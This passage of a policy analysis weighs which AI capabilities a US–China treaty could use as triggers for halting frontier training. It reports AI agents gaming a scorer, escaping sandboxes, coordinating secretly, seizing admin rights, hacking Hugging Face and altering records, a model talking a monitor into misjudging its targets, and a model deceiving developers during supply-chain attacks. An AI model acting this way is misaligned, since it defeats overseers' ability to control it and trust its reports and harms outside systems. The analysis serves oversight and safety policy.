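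It is unclear whether the dialogue met separately from the presidents or whether the incident channel is working. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected.

### What each government says about slowing down

On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that he had already resisted calls to slow development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. He sounded more flexible in November, when Frudd quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A government can regulate how companies test and secure their models without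 delaying the next one, and nothing Trump has said suggests he would support a pause.

Not all American politicians share his view. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and later that month Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". Her party has not adopted this as policy.

China's foreign ministry has dismissed American technology leaders' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering", so Trump's claim about China's position was right about slowing down. But the two leaders sounded different on the need for control. Hours after Trump's post, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, thinks the contrast lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power. China's rejection of a slowdown is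 compatible with its call for human control, because a government can insist on controllable systems while training them as fast as it can. Beijing might also see a slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead, and so as another restriction of the kind that Sullivan says it distrusts.

### A shared fear, but of what?

Officials have variously described the shared danger as models reaching criminals and terrorists, agents that nobody controls, misuse, and misunderstanding. Neither government offered in any of the agreements to give up a cyber capability of its own. A government might hide a fear of its own tools to avoid weakening its negotiating position. But the United States restricted foreigners' access to Mythos while the NSA reportedly used it, which suggests that Washington was not hiding such a fear.

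The origin of the 2026 talks therefore counts less against the mutual-fear test than it first seems to. Two governments that prize a capability can still be frightened into talking if each expects outsiders to get hold of it. This weaker kind of shared fear does not count towards the test, and so far it has produced talks about who may have the models and what to do after an accident.

Fear of accidents is closer to mutual fear in the strict sense, and it overlaps with cyber more than a list of separate red lines suggests. About 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July and tried to hide what they had done, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. No government ordered either intrusion. Washington and Beijing both want AI that can hack skillfully on command, but the same model may also be capable of hacking unasked, which neither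 wants. War on the Rocks also describes a military case, in which a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the two powers during the American operation against Iran in the spring.

### How much should the talks cover?

Those who have written about the dialogue mostly agree that it should cover cyber, but they disagree on what officials should do about it. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a short list of technical risks: offensive cyber, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The list leaves out persuasion and autonomous weapons. Under their proposal, experts would compare their methods of testing and protection, and neither government would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Red lines and limits on release might follow, but only after trust gradually returned.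 A government can accept cyber on such a list because it loses nothing by discussing it. It is less clear how much experts would share, because a good test of hacking skill can itself reveal usable flaws.

Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, hopes for more and thinks the two governments could define red lines around "AI-enabled cyber operations", biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. His cyber red line concerns operations that governments carry out, while the one IDAIS drew concerns what a model is able to do. Under his, Washington and Beijing could agree to leave hospitals or nuclear command alone while keeping all their cyber tools. MacCarthy and Schonander still think red lines are too much to expect from the next phase.

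Commentary in War on the Rocks would class the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what they build. It argues that great powers will be reluctant to accept any constraint on AI while its military value is so uncertain, and says there is no enforcement or verification in what the governments have agreed. It also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

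Chinese scholars have asked for similarly limited talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and nuclear command, but says China would not accept rules that America had defined alone. Her condition matters for any halt trigger, because someone has to write the test for whether it has been met. Experts from both countries have begun unofficial talks on common definitions, discussing a framework that sorts AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. With tiers, officials could treat a capability as serious without agreeing that it calls for a halt, instead of arguing over a single red line.

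McGuire is the only one of these commentators with a plan for reaching real limits. He too wants a narrow dialogue for now that excludes export controls. He thinks any agreement today would be impossible to verify and that China would probably break it. He would first close the gaps in the chip controls so that the American lead, which he puts at eight months, grows to 18 or 24. He argues that Beijing would then see American AI as a grave threat and accept limits on its own systems in return for "modest constraints" on America's. He also argues that China would keep its word, because the United States, with better models, would be likely to catch it cheating.

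In the earlier arithmetic, R is the harm a country expects from its rival's use. A longer American lead raises R for China and makes America more likely to discover a secret programme, but it doesn't change p, China's confidence that America would comply. It also lowers R for the United States, which would have less to fear from Chinese systems and so less reason to accept even modest constraints. McGuire could answer that a government with a two-year lead can safely give up a little of it. Trump believes the United States is already far ahead and has so far treated the lead as a reason to keep going.

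## What safety coverage would a shorter list lose?

Neither government has offered to limit its own hacking tools, so a list of triggers that both would sign today would probably leave out offensive cyber, and perhaps persuasion and battlefield autonomy too. Dropping a trigger does little harm if another would be met almost as soon, but a great deal if no other trigger covers the same danger.

Suppose negotiators dropped the three disputed triggers (offensive cyber, persuasion and battlefield autonomy) and kept five: self-replication, power seeking, deception of overseers, unsupervised self-improvement and help with mass-casualty weapons. A list's safety coverage is the set of dangerous developments for which its first trigger would fire early enough for governments to stop training before a catastrophe. Adding a trigger can make the first warning earlier but never later, so dropping one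 loses coverage only where it would have fired in time and every other trigger would have fired too late or not at all.

For illustration, say a cyber trigger would give timely warning of 60% of the catastrophes that begin with a system escaping its makers, and the other triggers together would do so for 50%. If the cyber trigger and the others catch cases independently of each other, the full list catches 80%, and dropping the cyber trigger loses 30 percentage points. If the others catch only cases that the cyber trigger would also catch, the full list catches 60%, and the loss is 10 points.

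A trigger can also fire too early to be useful, because once it has fired it can't signal a new danger. Chatbots and drones have already passed the most obvious thresholds for persuasion and battlefield autonomy, so those two triggers would add coverage only if negotiators found better thresholds.

### From each capability to a catastrophe

Hacking matters most to a system that people are trying to switch off. The system would have to escape its developer's computers, find others to run on, and copy its weights to them. Most of these steps involve hacking, unless the system can pay for what it needs. A good test of self-replication would therefore measure some hacking skill, even under a treaty that didn't mention hacking. But a system may be able to break out long before it can set itself up elsewhere, and a trigger that requires a complete copy would not fire until it could do both.

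A persuasive system could win over the people able to stop it. These might be only a few engineers and officials, some of whom would want to believe that the system was safe. The deception entry covers false assurances, but a true argument might work just as well, such as a warning that a rival will be ahead within weeks if the laboratory shuts the system down.

Control of weapons would not help a system escape, but it would make an escape more dangerous. A rogue system without weapons would have to use hacking or persuasion to cause physical harm, whereas one in command of an army's drones could do so directly. Even if no system escaped, automated command systems on two sides could escalate a war by reacting to each other, and none of the five remaining triggers would detect this in advance.

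| Path to catastrophe | Remaining trigger that might catch it | Earlier or later than the dropped trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A system hacks its way out and copies itself | Self-replication | Later, unless testers count each step of copying |
| A system hacks its way to more computing power | Power seeking | Later, once it has taken some |
| A system talks its overseers out of stopping it | Deception of overseers, if it lies | Later |
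| A system recruits helpers outside the laboratory | Power seeking | Later, once it has some |
| An escaped system takes command of weapons | Self-replication or power seeking | Later, and too late if the army had already connected it |
| Two automated armies escalate against each other | None | Never |
| A person uses any of the three capabilities to do harm | Mass-casualty weapons, if the harm involves them | Usually never |

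Most entries in the last column are "later" because the cyber trigger concerns a system's capabilities, while power seeking and much of deception are behaviours that appear only when the system has the opportunity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before using it more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use.

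### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest failure of control in 2026 happened during a hacking test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Agents stuck on the hardest exercises found a way to leave each other messages in shared software, and then to reach the internet through it.

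Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating but expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about, so they gained nothing from the attack.

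No person directed the attack, and the agents used flaws that nobody had known about, so the incident showed both hacking skill and a failure of control. OpenAI could end it once it noticed, but it took a long time to notice. The first agent left a message on 12 May, and by 26 May one had reached the internet. On 26 June agents gave themselves administrator's rights over the shared software, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the software and wiped the agents' message board without understanding what it was, although another team had seen some of the activity in late May. The agents rebuilt the board within days and got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. An alert exposed them on 19 July, by which time they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

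On the trimmed list, the power-seeking entry is the most likely to have fired. Taking administrator's rights that nobody had granted looks like an "undue" increase in power, so the line was arguably crossed on 26 June. But a trigger fires only when somebody notices that it has been met, which in practice would have been about 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. The deception entry might not have fired. The investigators found that agents had altered small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, but the agents were trying to fool a scorer about how they had solved an exercise, which the IDAIS entry probably does not cover.

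With the full list, the cyber trigger could have fired in April, when AISI watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network. OpenAI began training the model that drove the attack in May or June. A halt covering every company would have prevented the attack if governments had agreed on it within a few weeks and counted this kind of training, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, as a frontier training run. Under the narrower 2025 version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Anthropic would have paused one model while OpenAI kept training.

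So in the most favourable case, dropping cyber from the list would have lost about three months' warning. The model behind the attack was also for internal research only, so a trigger that merely delayed release, like the one the IDAIS scientists proposed in London, would have made no difference.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. If later systems hide their activity better, triggers that depend on noticing misbehaviour will fire even later. A test of ability would still give some warning, unless the model underperforms on purpose.

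### Simple break-ins

The agent that broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, in June had the much more ordinary task of researching public spending on medicine. It retrieved files that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

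This failure of control involved little skill. A cyber trigger set at the ability to breach well-defended networks would not have fired, and a trigger for misbehaviour could not have fired until somebody read the records. Documents released in parliament, and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. The agency's staff found the email the next day. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

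Anthropic found similar failures in its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. They used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, meaning that the fault lay more in the test than in the model.

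Anthropic changed its mind in September, after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and would take harmful actions to finish a task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its exercise or tried to hide what it was doing. These were still failures of control, though for that reason weaker ones than the failure at OpenAI.

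Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened about three months before AISI first saw a model complete its simulated attack, so a cyber trigger would have fired after the first known break-in, though nobody knew about it until August. Misbehaviour can evidently appear before or after hacking ability.

The Mythos 5 case also bears on persuasion. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have caught these incidents. It would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the targets were simulated. Something similar happened among OpenAI's agents, when one hesitated to run unauthorised code and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A persuasion trigger based on tests with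 people would have missed both cases, because neither involved changing a person's mind, so dropping it would have lost nothing here. The deception entry might also have missed the monitor's mistake, if Mythos 5 was misreading the evidence rather than lying about it.

### Skill without disobedience

AISI tested how often models attack targets nobody asked them to. In a simulation with the filters against hacking switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still did this occasionally after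 AISI rewrote the instructions to say only listed, local systems were in scope.

This failure of control happened in a simulation, and it is hard to say how far it would carry over to real settings. AISI thinks the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the setting was artificial. Astra also often asked for permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. When OpenAI gave models very hard exercises with tempting targets nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Negotiators who relied on a model's tendency to misbehave would have found Astra either more or less dangerous than its predecessor, depending on the test.

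Astra's lead is much clearer in hacking skill. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated research company with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the models' starting position easier than AISI intended, so a real company with a security team might have stopped them.

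The two Astra models did what AISI had asked them to do, so the result showed skill rather than a failure of control. Under the full list, it would have counted as a large step towards the escape path, but none of the five triggers on the trimmed list would have fired.

Testing for hacking has dangers of its own, however. The attack on Hugging Face and all four of Anthropic's incidents began in hacking tests. AISI also found 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two of its hacking exercises in late July, according to a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. None of the attempts succeeded. A treaty without a cyber trigger would need fewer tests of this kind, though developers would probably keep running them to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

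### Do dangerous capabilities arrive together?

Negotiators could drop cyber and lose little safety coverage if the other triggers tended to be met at about the same time. This is plausible because general training improves many skills at once. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's summary of AISI's first two years of testing, shows several skills improving together. Models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Over two years, their success on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to more than 40%, and by the end of 2025 they were outperforming researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry.

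However, two skills can improve together and still reach dangerous levels at different times. Developers' announcements give a rough idea of the gap.

| Date | Announcement | Field |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it cannot rule out that the model has reached a danger threshold | Biology and other mass-casualty weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High, the level below Critical | Biology and chemistry |
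| February 2026 | OpenAI first treats a model as High | Cyber |
| September 2026 | OpenAI designates GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its first model at that level in any field | Cyber |

OpenAI's models reached its High level in biology almost seven months before they reached it in cyber. If a treaty had set its biology trigger at that level, the shorter list would have halted training in the summer of 2025, well before any plausible cyber trigger, so dropping cyber would have lost no safety coverage. The models reached the Critical level in cyber first, and had not reached it in biology by September 2026. A treaty with its triggers at that level would therefore have lost its only warning by dropping cyber.

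Governments reluctant to stop would presumably prefer the higher level. The 2025 announcements were also precautions, since both companies said they lacked definitive evidence that their models had crossed the line. The announcements could not have triggered a halt under an agreement that required testers to prove a model had crossed it.

The dates are an imperfect guide, because each company defines its own levels and High in biology need not be equivalent to High in cyber. But a seven-month gap matters, because at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would nearly triple in that time.

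A treaty could also weaken the link between biology and hacking. If a biology trigger threatened to halt all training, a developer would have good reason to remove dangerous biology from its training data, but no similar reason to remove hacking material. AISI found in October 2026 that such filtering worked well on open-weight protein models and was selective, though further training might undo it. Nobody knows whether it would work as well on a large general model. If it did, the developer could keep its models' biology skills below the trigger while their hacking skills kept improving, and the shorter list would go longer without triggering a halt than the dates above suggest.

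The argument is weaker still for triggers based on behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that better training explains the improvement. This is good for control, but it means a model's hacking skill can rise while its tendency to misuse that skill falls. Under the shorter list, a well-behaved model with exceptional hacking skill would set off no trigger until somebody stole it, removed its training to refuse, or gave it a task that led it to misbehave.

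### When a person gives the order

The failures described so far were accidents, as Kwon told the Australian inquiry, but he added that someone with different intentions could do the same things deliberately. A trigger for loss of control would not fire in such a case, because the system would be doing what its operator wanted. Examples include the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group in 2025 and the fake accounts that AI runs on governments' behalf.

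In late November 2026 an attack disabled many of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes it as AI-powered. On the fifth day, millions of benefit recipients still could not use many of the services and the government had not said who was responsible, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. If criminals or a foreign service directed the attack, a cyber trigger is the only entry on the full list that could have warned of the ability they used.

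A halt would leave criminals the hacking ability they already have but limit what they could gain next. If training stopped at a given level of hacking skill, criminals using open-weight models would catch up to that level and then find it much harder to go further. Without a cyber trigger, their tools would keep improving until another trigger on the list halted frontier training.

The shorter list still covers the worst biological misuse because it includes help with mass-casualty weapons, whoever asks for it. It has no equivalent entry for attacks on infrastructure. A group could use AI to cut power to a large region in midwinter and kill many people without using a pathogen, and without any AI disobeying its operators or anyone lying to inspectors.

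## Can the disputed capabilities stay on the list in a narrower form?

Negotiators who could not accept the cyber line as the IDAIS scientists worded it in Beijing could narrow it instead of deleting it. They could limit it by who has the capability, what they attack with it, or whether anyone told the AI system to attack. They could also exempt armies and intelligence services, replace the halt with a milder response, or limit computation without naming any capability. Cyber is the best test of these options because the list would probably give less warning without it than without persuasion or battlefield autonomy.

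### Keeping the capability from outsiders

IDAIS wanted no system to be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A version that limits only who can have such a system might read: *nobody acting without a government's authority should be able to obtain an AI system capable of such attacks.* Both governments could easily sign that, since neither would give anything up. The rule would fill a gap in the shorter list, which has no entry for a criminal group that uses AI to cut off a region's electricity. It would do little about loss of control, because a system could escape from a government laboratory that held it legally.

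Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, shows how hard the rule would be to apply. The US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users in June 2026 after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. If a safeguard that someone can get around doesn't count, the public could obtain the capability as soon as Fable went on sale, and Anthropic crossed the line then; otherwise it never did. A treaty would need to settle this, for example by specifying how many hours of expert work a safeguard must withstand.

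Washington's remedy was to withdraw the product, which is the natural response to a breach of an access rule. A halt to training makes more sense for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. If these stay four to seven months behind the best restricted models, anyone could download something like April's Mythos Preview by about November. Negotiators could set the trigger at an open model reaching a given score, which inspectors could check without permission, but criminals would already have the model by then.

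The rule also depends on telling outsiders from insiders. *Insights into Cyberthreats and International Security in 2025* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes activity that increasingly blurs the line between criminal and state-sponsored hacking. A ministry could pass its tools to a gang and deny it. Days into the attack on Britain's benefits system, the government had still not named a culprit. For persuasion and drones, the rule comes too late, because outsiders can already run models small enough for a laptop or a drone.

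### Sparing hospitals and nuclear command

A rule about targets would let both governments keep their hacking tools but restrict their use against some networks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experps propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports two versions, both from participants in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would require a human decision before any AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure, so a person could still order an attack on a power station. Neither government has publicly endorsed either version.

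Governments have tried to protect such targets before. In 2015 a UN group of 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for state behavior online, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). One norm was that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The UN General Assembly endorsed the group's report that December. The same month, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The next UN group failed to agree on a report, largely because its members disagreed about how a state may respond to a cyberattack.

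The think tank interface argues that the norms often lack clarity, practical guidance and enforcement. It proposes seven "red flags" that would mark a state's operation as irresponsible, such as causing physical injuries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asserts in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that states have "openly broken" the taboo on cyber warfare and that AI makes attacks easier to launch.

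The United States and China each accuse the other of preparing to attack infrastructure. General Rudd accused China of this before the Senate, and Beijing Review (2025), a Chinese state magazine, reports that the NSA tried to plant code "designed to paralyze critical systems" in China's national time centre. Neither accusation is strong evidence, but if either is true, a state can prepare to disable a power grid without breaking the norm, which covers damage but not access. Code left in a network for spying can also look much like code left for sabotage.

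The 2015 accord between Presidents Obama and Xi restricted hacking according to its purpose. Neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies, but both could still steal state secrets. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking and more than a year before the accord. In December 2018 the United States charged two more Chinese hackers, and officials said their campaign had breached the accord. The accord may have restrained China for a time, but the decline is poor evidence that it did.

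A rule about targets can't easily serve as a trigger for a halt, because hospitals and ministries use the same browsers and operating systems, so no test could show that a model can break into one but not the other. The rule could still lower the chance that automated cyberattacks start a war, a danger that none of the five triggers on the shorter list would detect.

### Acting on what the AI does unasked

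A narrower line, based on conduct, might read: *no AI system should break into a computer system unless the people responsible for the AI have told it to.* This allows hacking on command, so it passes the mutual-fear test. There is some sign of interest in China. In *Ahead of Beijing*, three American specialists, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), describe a six-day visit in April to argue for cooperation on loss of control. They found a basis for structured dialogue and presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that a system is slipping out of control. Because they went as advocates and don't name the people they met privately, their account shows that Chinese experts would listen but doesn't establish that Beijing would sign an agreement.

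The June breach of Australia's Medicare portal meets this wording, but halting all frontier training over some non-public files would be disproportionate. If negotiators restored the IDAIS condition of serious losses, the breach would probably not count. They could compromise by counting a break-in only if the system also hid what it had done or tried to keep its access, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

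Timing is a bigger problem than wording. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell the Australian agency about the breach, so even a perfectly worded trigger would have fired late. The company that has to report would also be the one that has to stop training, which gives it a reason not to look closely at its own records. A treaty could counter this by making late reporting itself a violation, with a penalty worse than the halt. Governments would then need the power to search companies' logs, since otherwise they would learn only about incidents that companies chose to disclose.

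A trigger limited to actions outside a system's orders would catch crude break-ins that a test of advanced skill would miss, but it would not give early warning of a highly skilled and obedient system. The same wording suits weapons well because it would cover a drone that attacked outside its orders but not a swarm that carried out its orders.

### Exempting armies and intelligence services

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows how an exemption can work. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor operates them. If someone later uses such a system for civilian purposes, the law applies. The EU had a legal reason for the exemption, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

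A halt with this exemption would keep cyber on the list for everybody else. In 2026 that would cover most of the frontier, since companies train the leading models. But the word "exclusively" would make the exemption too narrow for the agencies it is meant to satisfy. The NSA uses Mythos, but Anthropic also offers it to civilian organisations, so Mythos would not qualify and a halt would still deprive the agency of the model's successor. If negotiators instead exempted every system that an army or intelligence service uses, they would exempt systems from several of the largest developers, which already sell to the Pentagon.

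Governments could get around the narrow wording by training models themselves. An intelligence service that took over a data centre and hired a company's engineers could keep training through the halt, with more money than almost any other user and less outside scrutiny. Its systems would be no easier to control. OpenAI eventually disclosed its agents' break-ins, but a secret laboratory might never disclose its own.

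The US and Chinese governments would probably ask for a carve-out anyway. Neither joined a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit attended by 85 countries, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's representative promised to avoid an arms race but said his country would "advance military intelligentization". Fujimoto and Benz would instead have outside parties check military systems more rigorously than companies now check their own. Inspectors could not do this under a carve-out, and they could not easily confirm that a site was exempt because they could not enter it.

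### Notifying first and halting later

Negotiators could also attach different consequences to different entries. The cyber line would become: *a government that finds such a capability in a system under its jurisdiction must tell the other within seven days and join a review; both must halt frontier training runs if the system attacks without orders.* Finding the capability, which governments prize, would then trigger only notice and a review, and the halt would be reserved for the danger both governments fear.

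On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber. Under this rule, Washington would have had to notify Beijing by 14 August, and the review might have begun before OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. But Beijing could have read the announcement the day it came out. Notification matters more for a model that nobody announces, and in that case the other government has no way of knowing that it should have been notified.

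The review would also have trouble getting evidence. American officials could hardly show Chinese engineers the flaws Astra had found until someone had repaired them. Until then, reviewers would have only the developer's summary, and a claim that a country's newest model can break into hardened systems may sound more like a threat than a disclosure.

The two governments nominally have a channel for AI incidents, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that their public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Experience with their military hotline is discouraging. In AsiaOne's report, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to reply until the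 top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Such a delay would not matter much for a review, but it could be disastrous if two automated defences were already retaliating against each other.

Even so, notification has an advantage over deletion because it would keep hacking tests in the treaty. A model that hid its skill in those tests would still breach the deception line, and governments could later agree to a stricter response without arguing again about what to test.

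### Capping computation and naming no capability

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), almost entirely avoids the argument over the list by limiting computation instead of capabilities. MIRI would rather limit capabilities, but thinks nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

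| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The drafters also want every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be moved to declared sites and monitored. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with unregistered chips could therefore train a small model but would struggle to train a banned one.

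The cap would stop dangers that nobody has thought to name, provided they come from larger training runs, so it protects against loss of control more broadly than the other five options. It would also stop the next models for hacking, headquarters planning and medicine. The drafters acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI and end America's technological lead. Existing models would stay in use, including the 50 to 100 that the drafters counted above the cap by mid-2025, so the NSA could keep Mythos.

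Coverage of the other prized capabilities would be patchy. The drone recogniser described earlier is far too small to need a report, and the drafters suggest refining their definition of AI to exclude image recognition. Small models could also keep becoming more persuasive. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computation is a better guide to risk in military AI than in AI generally, but if so, that is probably true of large command systems and not of drones.

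The dispute over capabilities would also reach the draft's technical body, which may pause a monitored run that shows worrying abilities and would have to decide whether skilled hacking is one of them. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions. Each could also block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because both must agree before inspectors go in. The draft therefore relies partly on the parties' own intelligence to catch cheating. It lists cyber capabilities among the permitted means, which suggests that enforcement would depend partly on American and Chinese hacking.

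A fixed cap also becomes less effective over time, because each year developers have needed only about a third as much computation to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of today's 10²⁶ runs in a little over four years. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower their threshold whenever a model matched the previous best on a broad set of tests with less computation. The MIRI drafters would slow the trend by banning research that makes training more efficient. To enforce that ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations, which many democracies would find hard to accept.

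Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a related weakness. As the supply of computing power grows during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. In his worked example the agreement holds for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, still far short of the decades the drafters have in mind. The drafters do let the two governments limit how many AI chips anyone makes, which might help the agreement last longer. Gan also finds that a leader who pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because the follower learns partly from the leader and has less to copy as it catches up. If American officials believed that, they might find a cap easier to accept.

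### What inspectors would learn

Any option negotiators chose would require compliance checks, which could reveal secrets. Coe and Vaynman showed how this risk has prevented arms control agreements. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* explains why it is a particular problem for AI. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's networks to estimate what an AI system could do to them, and few governments would give that knowledge to a rival.

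| Option | What inspectors would need to see | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it from outsiders | Customer records and the developer's security | Which agencies use the model, and how to steal it |
| Spare some targets | The protected networks and any hostile code in them | Weak points in a grid or hospital system |
| Act on unasked conduct | Complete logs of what agents did | Flaws the agents used, and customers' work |
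| Exempt the military | Enough of a military site to confirm its purpose | What the armed forces are building |
| Notify and review | Results of hacking tests | Unrepaired flaws, and ways to get more out of a model |
| Cap computation | Chips, power use and some training code and data | Site security and training methods |

The last column matters most for the joint review, because good testers try to bring out a model's best performance. The paper's example is telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction and greatly improved performance on many tasks. A tester who shares such a technique helps the rival improve its own models. A reliable score for hacking skill also gives a target to any government that wants a better hacking model.

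It is safer for inspectors to check a developer's statement than to search for unknown capabilities. Checking whether a developer used the amount of computation it declared requires only a yes or no answer, while testing what a model can do may reveal things its owner did not know. The paper compares the safer approach to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. This approach suits a cap on computation better than a test of hacking ability.

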